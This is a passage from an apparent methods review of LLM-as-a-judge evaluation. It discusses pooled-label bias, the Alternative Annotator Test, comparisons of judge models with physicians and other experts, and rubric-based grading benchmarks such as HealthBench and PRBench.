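He et al. developed a fairer comparison and applied it to three existing datasets. The items are all code or text about code, and most are far shorter than a literature review or an investment report. In one dataset, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. In another, six volunteers rated 400 commit messages on how well they explained what had changed and why. In the third, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code.

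He and his co-authors first sorted the items into high, partial and low consensus. For the code summaries, high consensus meant that all three people gave the same grade, partial that two did, and low that all three differed. For the commit messages, they used the gap between the highest and lowest grades, and counted a gap of two or more points as low consensus. Low-consensus messages made up 45% of the set for "what" and 50% for "why", which would not have been visible in a single overall figure.

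Next, within each group, they held out each rater in turn and compared that person's grades with the median grade of the others. They calculated one alpha from all these comparisons. They compared the judge model's grades with the median of the full panel. Both the human raters and the judge were now compared with a pooled label, so pooling gave neither an advantage.

This still leaves a problem with how items enter the low-consensus group. Suppose one rater misreads a good summary and gives it a 1 while the others give it a 5. That mistake puts the summary in the low-consensus group, so the group contains a disproportionate share of the raters' mistakes. The judge's mistakes don't affect which items are selected, so the judge looks better on this group than it should.

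He and his co-authors used two controls for this. First, they split the six raters into two groups of three, using one group to decide which items were disputed and the other to score both the humans and the judge. They repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first group. Second, they put a human in the judge's place, had the remaining raters decide which items were disputed, and checked whether the human "judge" also seemed to beat those raters.

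On disputed commit messages, GPT-4 agreed more with the pooled label for "why" (alpha of 0.63) than the raters did with each other (0.40). A held-out rater had an alpha of 0.57 with the pooled label, so most of GPT-4's lead came from the pooling, and the rest was not statistically significant. The lead fell to 0.03 when separate raters chose the items. GPT-4 still had a small but significant lead of 0.07 when compared with individual raters without pooling.

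On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out human by 0.43 on content adequacy for both Java and Python. But a human in the judge's place had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Under the same conditions, GPT-4-turbo's lead was only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. The 0.43 lead is therefore no reason to think the model judges disputed summaries better than a person does.

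He and his co-authors also ran three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The table gives alphas over all items. "Original judge" is the judge model that performed best in the study behind each dataset.

| Quality rated | Human with human | Held-out human | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, adequacy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
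| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Python summaries, adequacy | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Python summaries, fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages, what | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
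| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The held-out human scored higher than every judge model in every row. For the three newer models, the difference was always significant. The original judges for readability and for "why" had looked better than the humans on the usual comparison, but both scored lower than the held-out human.

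The newer models were not clearly better than the original judges. Opus 4.8 beat the original judge in four of the nine rows, and the other two models each did so in two. The comparison used the original studies' prompts word for word, so prompts written for the newer models might have produced better results. Even newer models, such as Opus 5.5, are also available.

The shortfall also appears on undisputed items. On the code summaries that all three people graded identically, the newer models had alphas of only 0.52 to 0.68 for content adequacy. The human score on these items is 1 by definition, which exaggerates the gap. For the commit messages, the researchers therefore ran a check that selected high-consensus items without using the held-out rater's grades. Human agreement on those items fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", and GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower.

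For evaluators who need one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. For each item *i*, let $C_i$ be the average distance between two people's grades and $D_i$ the average distance between the judge's grade and a person's. $R_i$ is the distance to be expected from a random scorer who uses each grade as often as people do overall. Then

$$\mathrm{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - C_i)$$

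A random scorer gets 0 and a typical human rater gets 1. Items count for more when people agree on them. If people use all five grades equally often, an item with grades 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one with 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one with 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 on "what" and 0.76 on "why". The measure gives disputed items little weight by design, so He and his co-authors want evaluators to report it alongside the results for each consensus group.

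The raters in these datasets were mostly volunteers and students grading short texts. A panel of physicians or investment analysts might disagree more, or for better reasons, so the gaps may differ in size for long analyses. The usual comparison will still be flawed, because the flaw comes from the arithmetic of pooling.

### The alternative annotator test

An alpha of 0.60 doesn't settle whether a judge model can replace experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a statistical test for this decision. The test also holds out one human at a time.

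Suppose three experts and a judge model each give verdicts on the same 100 reviews. The evaluator sets aside the first expert and checks, for each review, whether that expert or the judge better matches the other two experts. Say they match equally well on 70 reviews, the expert does better on 18 and the judge does better on 12. Ties count for both sides, so the judge does at least as well as the expert on 82% of the reviews, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 88%.

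The judge is behind, but it is also much cheaper, so Calderon and colleagues let it fall short by a margin, ε. If $\rho^f$ is the judge's figure (0.82) and $\rho^h$ is the expert's (0.88), the judge beats this expert when a significance test supports

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

They suggest an ε of 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The margin is widest for experts because their time costs the most. The judge in the example wins with an ε of 0.2 but not with 0.1, because its shortfall of 0.06 is significantly smaller than 0.2 but not significantly smaller than 0.1.

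The evaluator repeats the comparison for each expert and corrects for having run several tests. The winning rate is the share of experts the judge beats. The judge passes if this share is at least one half, so with three experts it has to beat at least two.

The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that all of them have labelled. This is a modest amount of work for short answers but a lot for investment reports. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each rated only ten pairs of texts, which was too few for the winning rate to be informative.

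Calderon and his co-authors tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 matched human judges. The experts there had labelled only about 82 items each on average, so too little data may be part of the reason.

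Results also varied between the qualities being judged within a dataset. For images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed the test for describing colour, but these models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A model could likewise pass when judging how clearly a literature review is written but fail when judging whether its claims are accurate, so each quality needs its own test.

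Trying many judges makes it more likely that at least one will pass. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applies the test to the grading of students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of the 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 42% of the 5,787 attempts (about 56 per criterion) did. Some may have passed by chance, so an evaluator who picks one of these combinations should test it again on new answers.

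*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version by a team that includes all three of the original test's developers, does not require the same people to label every item. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge model's label, and compares the alpha of the mixed panel with that of the human panel. The test repeats this over many random samples of the items. By default, the judge passes if it increases disagreement by less than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 pairings of a judge model with a dataset passed, and 95 did when each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets.

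### What a pass leaves open

Because of the margin, ε, a pass shows only that a judge model is not much worse than an expert. The evaluator sets ε according to how much worse is acceptable. Calderon and colleagues found that the models they examined passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05.

A pass also means little if the human panel was weak. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge giving random answers could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend using their test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish how well the human annotators agreed, so that nobody can get a judge to pass by choosing poor annotators.

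A useless judge can pass the original test when most of the grades are the same. In the set of news summaries that Narayanan also used, 89% of the experts' pooled grades for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. A judge that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the held-out expert on nearly every item. Kappa corrects for this problem, and Calderon and his co-authors offer a similar remedy that gives more weight to items with rare grades.

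Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the humans. If experts and judge are both too easily impressed by a confident research proposal, they will agree, and the judge will pass. Where the right answers are known, passing does seem to go with accuracy. Omar and her co-authors had one such dataset, made up of small photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as a typical human on it, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But an analysis has no answer key, and its quality is harder to judge than the contents of a photograph.

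A judge can also pass the test by agreeing with the majority of annotators. Four models passed when compared with all the annotators of a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Similarly, a judge could pass against a group of experts while disagreeing with those from a minority school of thought.

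Passing a test of agreement on single verdicts also doesn't guarantee that a judge model will rank systems correctly. The biased judge in the invented example agreed with the experts on 92.5% of the reviews, which could easily be enough to pass, but a developer who relied on it would have chosen the wrong system.

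## Which of two analyses is better: judge models against experts

The third premise in the case for judge models is that they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. A direct test is to show a judge model and several experts the same pairs of analyses and ask which in each pair is better. The results so far vary widely, even for a single judge model. GPT-5.5's ranking of four clinical AI systems had a slightly negative correlation with the physicians' ranking. But on AI-written research reports, GPT-5.5 agreed with experts more often than those experts agreed with each other.

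### Advice on health

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of LLM judges on specialist text in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer them. Ten registered dietitians compared the two answers to each diet question, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, first with a plain prompt and then with an instruction to act as an expert in the field. Twenty lay people, ten per field, also chose the better answers.

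| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 as an "expert", with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 as an "expert", with lay people | 76% | 76% |

Guessing between two answers would give about 50% agreement, so in dietetics GPT-4 was 14 points above chance and the experts were 25 points above. But the sample is tiny. Every GPT-4 figure is a multiple of 4%, which is one question out of 25, so the expert instruction improved agreement by one question per field, and the gap between GPT-4 and the experts is about three questions. The multiples of 4% also suggest that the researchers compared GPT-4 with a single pooled verdict per question. If so, GPT-4 scored below the experts even though the comparison favoured it.

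Szymanski and her co-authors suspect that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people because developers mostly use lay people's ratings to train their models. That is plausible, but judge models don't always agree more with lay people than with experts. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, the judge model agreed moderately with experts and hardly at all with crowdworkers.

The reasons the experts and GPT-4 gave for their choices are more informative than the percentages. The experts rejected answers they thought could hurt someone. One psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, because patients who arrive with a fixed self-diagnosis are hard to help. A dietitian complained that an answer did not warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated details from the answers and described how well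 they followed the question. They often left out the harms the experts had pointed out.

GPT-4 and the experts also judged clarity differently. The experts wanted simple words and an order that a patient could follow. One psychologist liked a short answer because a longer one might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The experts valued detail when it taught the client something useful, while GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one. On questions about clarity, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 55% of the time and with the psychologists 70% of the time. When GPT-4 acted as an expert, these figures changed to 60% and 40%, though each is based on only about ten questions.

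Another weakness of GPT-4's explanations as evidence is that the researchers asked for them after it had chosen, so they may not describe what led to the choice.

In June 2026 Feng and colleagues ran a much larger test with much stronger judge models. They collected 620 questions from 30 specialties that doctors had asked while treating patients, and had 149 physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each physician received questions from their own specialty. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs of answers, including pairs that contained their own answers.

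The physicians agreed with each other on 74% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the quality they were judging. The researchers used a lenient definition of agreement, counting two verdicts as agreeing if they were within one step on a five-point scale, so "About equal" agreed with both "A is somewhat better" and "B is somewhat better". Weighted kappa was only 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

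For the judge models, Feng and her co-authors compared rankings of the four systems instead of single verdicts. Four systems make six pairs, so ranking them on five qualities means ordering 30 pairs. The last column below is calculated from the published correlations, assuming no ranks were tied.

| Judge | Average Kendall's tau with physicians | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
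| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Jury of all three | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

A random order would get about 15 pairs right. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much higher than the physicians did, and the jury that included it did no better than chance.

With only four systems, though, one swapped pair changes the tau for a quality by 0.33, even if the physicians hardly distinguished between the two systems. On accuracy, the physicians gave Claude a win difference of −1.5 points and Gemini −2.1, and they called the two equal in 45% of direct comparisons. Ranking Gemini ahead of Claude would still lower a judge model's tau for accuracy by 0.33. The physicians were much firmer about GPT-5.5, which they ranked last on all five qualities.

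The physicians judged OpenEvidence the best system on every quality, and Feng and her co-authors report that the judge models generally agreed. But GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have put another system first on at least one quality, because each had a negative average tau. A judge that puts OpenEvidence first gets at least three of the six pairs right, so its tau for that quality cannot be negative.

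The judge models' judgments also showed larger gaps between systems than the physicians' did. This may be partly because their prompt included an instruction to avoid ties. The models also ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more.

The physicians' verdicts varied with answer length. The table shows each system's win difference when its answer was the longer of the two and when it was the shorter.

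| | Accuracy, longer | Accuracy, shorter | Completeness, longer | Completeness, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9 | 17.2 | 54.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | −23.2 | 29.2 | −41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1 | −20.9 | 16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | −25.5 | 18.4 | −37.1 |

Longer answers naturally tend to be more complete, but there is no obvious reason for them to be more accurate. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and when its answer was the longer one, the physicians rated it about level with its rivals on accuracy. Its short answers may therefore partly explain why it ranked last. Answer length was not randomized, and a system may write more on questions it can answer better, so the effect of length could be smaller than it looks. Still, when GPT-5.5 as a judge disagreed with the physicians about its own answers, the physicians may have been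 partly at fault.

OpenEvidence ran the surveys and had a stake in the outcome. The questions came from its platform, and it paid the physicians who took part. None of the paper's authors work for the company, and the statistician did not know which system was which during the analysis. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 34 points among physicians who had an account with it and 23 among those who did not. Its lead was 14 points on questions from HealthBench, which the company had not supplied. Feng and her co-authors also discuss another 2026 study, in which 12 physicians at one institution rated general-purpose models above specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several qualities. So experts disagree about first place too. But much of the disagreement between the physicians and the judge models concerned the order of the other three systems, where OpenEvidence had little to gain.

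### AI work against human work

Zhao and colleagues' study of literature reviews included human-written drafts as one of its ten competitors. The experts ranked the human drafts first on all five questions. Qwen3-235B, a judge model given 500 of the same comparisons, ranked them eighth on all five.

The experts' ratings put the human drafts 220 points ahead of those by GPT-5.2, the best AI system, which implies that the human drafts would win about 78% of the time. Qwen's ratings favored GPT-5.2 by a much larger margin of 2,180 points, which implies odds of more than 200,000 to one.

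The table gives the results for each question. Zhao and colleagues published the first three columns of figures. The last column gives the correlations recalculated from their published ratings without the human drafts.

| Question | Qwen with experts | Experts with each other | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 0.55 | 0.78 |
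| Claim support | 55.4% | 55.6% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Paper structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Overall utility | 60.6% | 86.1% | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Zhao and her co-authors conclude that judge models can tell whether a review covers the literature but fail at judging synthesis, meaning how a review organises the field and what research it suggests. The last column suggests a different explanation. Qwen ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did on structure and research suggestions, and agreed with them least on coverage. Most of its disagreement with the experts about the ranking comes from where it placed the human drafts.

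This calculation has limits. With the human drafts included, the published ratings give correlations of 0.50 to 0.65, slightly higher than the paper's 0.43 to 0.55, so the paper probably used a somewhat different set of comparisons for the experts' ranking. The nine AI systems also differ widely in quality. The experts rated GPT-5.2 more than 1,000 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost any competent reader would put those two in the right order. The pairs Qwen ranked wrongly on overall utility were close in rating.

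The experts' agreement with each other also complicates the paper's reading. On research suggestions, they agreed only 55.6% of the time, less often than Qwen agreed with them. Zhao and her co-authors write that the experts agreed with each other more often than two judge models did on structure and research suggestions, and take this as a sign that the experts were responding to real quality. In their own figures, however, Qwen agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2, another judge model, about 74% of the time on both questions, while the experts agreed 63.9% of the time on structure and 55.6% on research suggestions. The experts had a clear shared view only on coverage and overall utility, the two questions on which Qwen fell far behind.

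Even the experts' figures are uncertain. The paper does not report how many verdicts they are based on, but all five are multiples of 1/36, which would fit a sample of only 36 pairs of verdicts. In a sample that small, 55.6% has a margin of error of about 16 points. This may be why the experts appear to agree much more on overall utility than on most of its parts.

The experts had an advantage in judging whether claims were supported because they could follow citations and search for papers, while the judge model had only the two drafts.

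Stronger judge models came much closer to the experts' ranking. On overall utility, GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the experts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.81, compared with 0.47 for Qwen. On claim support, GPT-5.4 reached only 0.37 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.61. The models got these scores without special help, and all of them did better when Zhao and her co-authors added examples of expert verdicts and human-written suggestions to the prompt.

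Every comparison in *GDPval* also includes a human professional's work. Patwardhan and colleagues based their automated grader on GPT-5 and trained it to make these comparisons as experts do. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures show no sign that the grader rejected human writing wholesale, as Qwen did, but it is unclear whether the training or the stronger model explains the difference.

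The two percentages give half credit when one verdict is a tie and the other is not. If a win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the human as 0, the agreement between verdicts *H* and *A* is

$$1 - |H - A|$$

Random verdicts would score 50% if there were no ties and 56% if all three outcomes were equally common. The grader therefore beat chance by about two-thirds to three-quarters as much as the experts did, a larger gap than five points out of 71 might suggest. Patwardhan and colleagues say that measures such as Krippendorff's alpha are hard to apply here because the verdicts are ordered grades, but alpha can account for that order.

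The average also hides differences between models. The grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts on work by the more capable OpenAI models. Agreement was highest for the weakest systems, where the human's work was usually the obvious winner, so a grader that always chose it would have scored well. The researchers left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably. Some required internet access, for example, and others involved sounds it could not make out.

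### Research ideas and reports

Two recent studies of AI-generated research come closest to supporting the third premise. In the first, *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to score 72 ideas for AI research. The ideas came from six systems, including two of the researchers' own, all running on GPT-6 Astra. The experts did not know which system an idea came from. They scored each one separately on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness (whether the argument holds together).

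Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. Four weaker judge models had lower correlations with the experts, the lowest being 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. Astra matched the experts on every quality except soundness, on which the experts also agreed least with each other.

The soundness scores may partly reflect how fully an idea is written up. When Liu and her co-authors had the ideas expanded into longer plans without changing the central idea, the judge models' soundness scores for one of the systems rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while their importance scores fell slightly.

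Whether 0.59 amounts to parity depends on a detail. Liu and her co-authors describe it as a correlation with "the human scores". This could mean each expert's scores in turn, in which case Astra did as well as an expert. It could also mean the average of the three, and then pooling would have helped Astra. If every pair of raters has a correlation of *r*, one more equally good rater has a correlation with the average of *k* others of

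$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

With *r* at 0.57 and *k* at 3, this gives 0.67. By that standard, Astra's 0.59 would fall short of an expert.

The sample is small in either case. For a single quality, a correlation of 0.59 across 72 ideas has a 95% interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.72. The researchers also used a second judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, for their main results, but did not compare it with the experts. The ideas were only proposals, which experts tended to overrate in the study by Si and colleagues.

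The second study, *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), used finished reports. An automated pipeline refined each of 40 research ideas, carried out small experiments and wrote up the results. Fifty people recruited online, all with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI, each compared one pair of reports. Five people judged each of the ten pairs, and GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs by the same criteria.

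GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement with individual verdicts, so neither benefits from pooling. GPT-5.5's rate was also fairly close to the highest possible, since the experts were so divided that a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individuals only 72% to 78% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the same report as the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

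Ten pairs are far too few to settle the matter, though. The 95% interval around GPT-5.5's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The participants knew the field in general but did not necessarily specialize in the subject of the report they read. Two of the authors also founded a company that sells research-discovery tools, and the paper later uses GPT-5.5's verdicts as evidence that its own method produces good ideas. The authors disclose these interests and call the human part of the study small.

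### Why the results differ

The strength of the judge model clearly matters. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single study, where the texts and the experts stay the same. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the experts' rankings of literature reviews much more than Qwen3-235B did, and agreement on research ideas rose steadily with the strength of the judge. This suggests that the 2024 results for GPT-4 are a poor guide to what current models can do. But strength alone is not enough, because GPT-5.5 did well on research reports and badly on clinical answers.

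Agreement between judge models and experts also depends on the quality being judged, though less consistently. GPT-4 agreed with psychologists about accuracy 80% of the time but with dietitians only 56%, on about ten questions each. The pattern is clearest for claim support, which a reader can assess properly only by opening the cited papers. Even GPT-5.4 ranked the systems very differently from the experts on this quality.

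How well the experts agree with each other matters more than either. The table sorts the percent-agreement results by expert-expert agreement.

| What they compared | Experts with each other | Judge model with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Literature reviews, overall utility (Zhao and colleagues) | 86% | 61% |
| Literature reviews, coverage (Zhao and colleagues) | 83% | 59% |
| Diet advice (Szymanski and colleagues) | 75% | 64% |
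| Mental health advice (Szymanski and colleagues) | 72% | 60% |
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 71% | 66% |
| Literature reviews, structure (Zhao and colleagues) | 64% | 60% |
| AI research reports (Artiles and colleagues) | 58% | 68% |
| Literature reviews, research suggestions (Zhao and colleagues) | 56% | 62% |
| Literature reviews, claim support (Zhao and colleagues) | 56% | 55% |

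Agreement between judge models and experts varies little across the studies, from 55% to 68%, while agreement among experts ranges from 56% to 86%. Whether a judge model appears to match experts has therefore depended mainly on how much the experts disagreed with each other. Because the studies treat ties differently, small differences between rows are not meaningful, but the overall pattern is clear.

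The third premise is thus easiest to satisfy when experts barely agree with each other, but satisfying it then shows little about the judge model. Two experts who agree on 58% of choices between two reports are only eight points above chance, so a model can match them without being much good. Coverage and overall utility are a better test. Experts agreed on these over 80% of the time, so there was evidently a difference for a judge to find, and Qwen mostly missed it. The published results for stronger models cover only the ranking of systems, so it would be useful to know how a current model does on these same comparisons.

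Small samples also weaken the favourable results. The two studies in which a judge model matched or beat the experts used 72 ideas and ten pairs of reports, respectively. The result for professional work, where the grader did somewhat worse than the experts, is based on far more material.

The last difference is who wrote the texts. In the study of research ideas, one model generated everything the judge read. In the study of reports, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up every idea and a single pipeline turned them all into reports. A judge model's bias toward a particular kind of author could therefore have had little effect. The worst rankings came from comparisons between different kinds of author, where Qwen compared human with AI writing and GPT-5.5 compared its own answers with its competitors'. The grader for professional work fits this pattern too, since it did worse on the output of its own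 developer's stronger models.

This can't explain everything, because both sets of answers in the 2024 study came from OpenAI models and GPT-4 still disagreed with the dietitians and psychologists. But it does affect how far the favourable results apply to other comparisons. A developer comparing two versions of its own literature review system is in a situation much like that of the researchers who found good agreement. If the developer wants to know whether its system beats a competitor's, or writes better reviews than a person, its situation is closer to the studies in which the judge model got the ranking wrong.

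## Rubrics: checking an analysis point by point

A judge model that compares two analyses has to determine what makes one better, and in several studies its criteria differed from the experts'. A rubric leaves most of that judgment to experts, who write down in advance what a good answer to a particular question contains. The model only checks whether an analysis meets each criterion.

Rubrics put most of the experts' work at the start. For each task in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work, an expert spent three to eight hours collecting the files, solving the task and writing a rubric. The rubrics have 71 criteria on average. Direct comparisons need experts again for every new system, but a judge model can apply a finished rubric to any number of systems.

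### Writing and scoring a rubric

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) gave their experts rules for writing the criteria in *PRBench*, a set of 1,100 legal and financial questions from Scale AI. Each criterion should test one thing, include all the information needed to check it, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on the verdict. For a literature review, "covers privacy well" would not be objective enough. "Explains the main attacks and the defenses against them" tests two things, and a review might do only one. Criteria also shouldn't overlap, or an analysis loses points twice for one mistake. The hardest rule to follow is that the criteria should together cover everything a perfect answer would contain.

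The experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. Weights of 8 or more are for essentials and weights of 1 to 3 for details that are nice to have. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing a section of the tax code that has nothing to do with the question. A short rubric in this style for the two reviews of federated learning might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Review A | Review B |
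|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what goes wrong when devices hold very different data | +8 | yes | yes |
| States that attackers can recover private data from the updates that devices share | +8 | yes | no |
| States that adding noise to protect privacy usually lowers a model's accuracy | +6 | no | yes |
| Explains why at least one open problem remains unsolved | +5 | yes | yes |
| Says how the author chose the papers | +3 | no | yes |
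| Claims that encrypting the updates stops the finished model from revealing private data | −9 | yes | no |

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark from 2025, divides the points an answer earns by the highest total it could have earned. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $m_j$ is 1 when the analysis meets it and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

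The positive weights add up to 30. Review A earns 21 points and loses 9 for the false claim about encryption, so it scores 12/30, or 0.40. Review B scores 22/30, or 0.73.

If the judge model overlooks the false claim, review A's score rises to 0.70 and the two reviews look about equally good. If it wrongly marks review A as explaining how the author chose the papers, the score rises by only 0.10. Most agreement figures count these two mistakes equally.

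### HealthBench and the physicians

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria. Physicians wrote most of the criteria to apply to a single conversation each, but 34 are general and apply to many. OpenAI also published a test set for graders, in which two to five physicians judged whether an answer met one of the general criteria. It has 29,511 such judgments.

The usual measure on this set is macro F1. The F1 score for a single verdict, such as "met", combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of cases where that verdict is correct that the grader catches. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always answering "met". A grader that guessed at random, giving each verdict as often as the physicians usually do, would score 0.5.

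*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open-weight model, on this set. Gemma scored 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. The comparison is fair because both scores measure agreement with individual physicians' verdicts. Gemma was therefore slightly better than another physician at predicting a physician's verdict, although both were closer to guessing than to perfect agreement.

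The test covers only the 34 general criteria. Its result may not carry over to the specific criteria, because Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1, OpenAI's own grader, on the general criteria but more lenient on the specific ones.

Scores also depend heavily on the grader. Theimer-Lienhard and his co-authors had two models grade the same answers to the HealthBench questions. The answers scored 59.9% with Gemma as the grader and 69.3% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the hardest questions, they scored 34.4% and 50.2%, respectively. A HealthBench score therefore means little without the name of the grader, and two systems' scores are comparable only if the same model graded both.

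*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, with 1,022 criteria. Pairs of physicians judged whether an AI answer met each criterion, and they agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items that both judged (kappa 0.51). The researchers then tested nine judge configurations, each pairing a model with a setting for how much it reasons before answering. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, compared with 0.756 for the physicians.

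At first sight even the worst judge beat the physicians. But Hisada and colleagues compared the judges with final verdicts, reached after a group that included physicians had settled the disagreements, and they compared the physicians only with each other. This is the same advantage that a pooled label gives a judge. A rough calculation shows how much it matters. If both physicians are right with probability *a* and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

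$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

For this to equal 0.756, *a* must be about 0.86. "Met" and "not met" were about equally common, so F1 is close to plain accuracy here. By this estimate, the best judge, with an F1 of 0.851, was about as accurate as a single physician, and the other judges were less accurate. If the physicians tended to make the same mistakes, their real accuracy was lower than 86%.

The best judge was Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning turned off. It did worse with reasoning on, and so did Claude Sonnet 5.5, though only slightly. GPT-6.1-Sol came last. When the judge graded the same answers twice against criteria with identical wording, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

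### Law, finance and professional files

To choose a judge for *PRBench*, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On macro F1, the experts were slightly ahead, at 0.813 against 0.802 for GPT-4.1. The researchers compared each model with one expert at a time, so pooling the experts' grades did not raise the models' scores, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did match the experts. The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

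The tasks in *MKA* require more than text. In one, the agent has to use maps and elevation data to work out which of a city council's buildings are best suited to solar panels, then write a report with a ranked table of the top five. A judge would miss the maps in such a report if it read only the text, and the formulas in a spreadsheet if it saw only a picture. Singh and colleagues therefore made the judge an agent too. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, and it can look at the pages as a reader would see them and run code to inspect the files.

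Three experts graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had produced it. Any two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and the judge agreed with an expert 96.2% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.996 between experts and 0.911 between the judge and an expert. The judge disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as another expert did, but still on only one verdict in 26.

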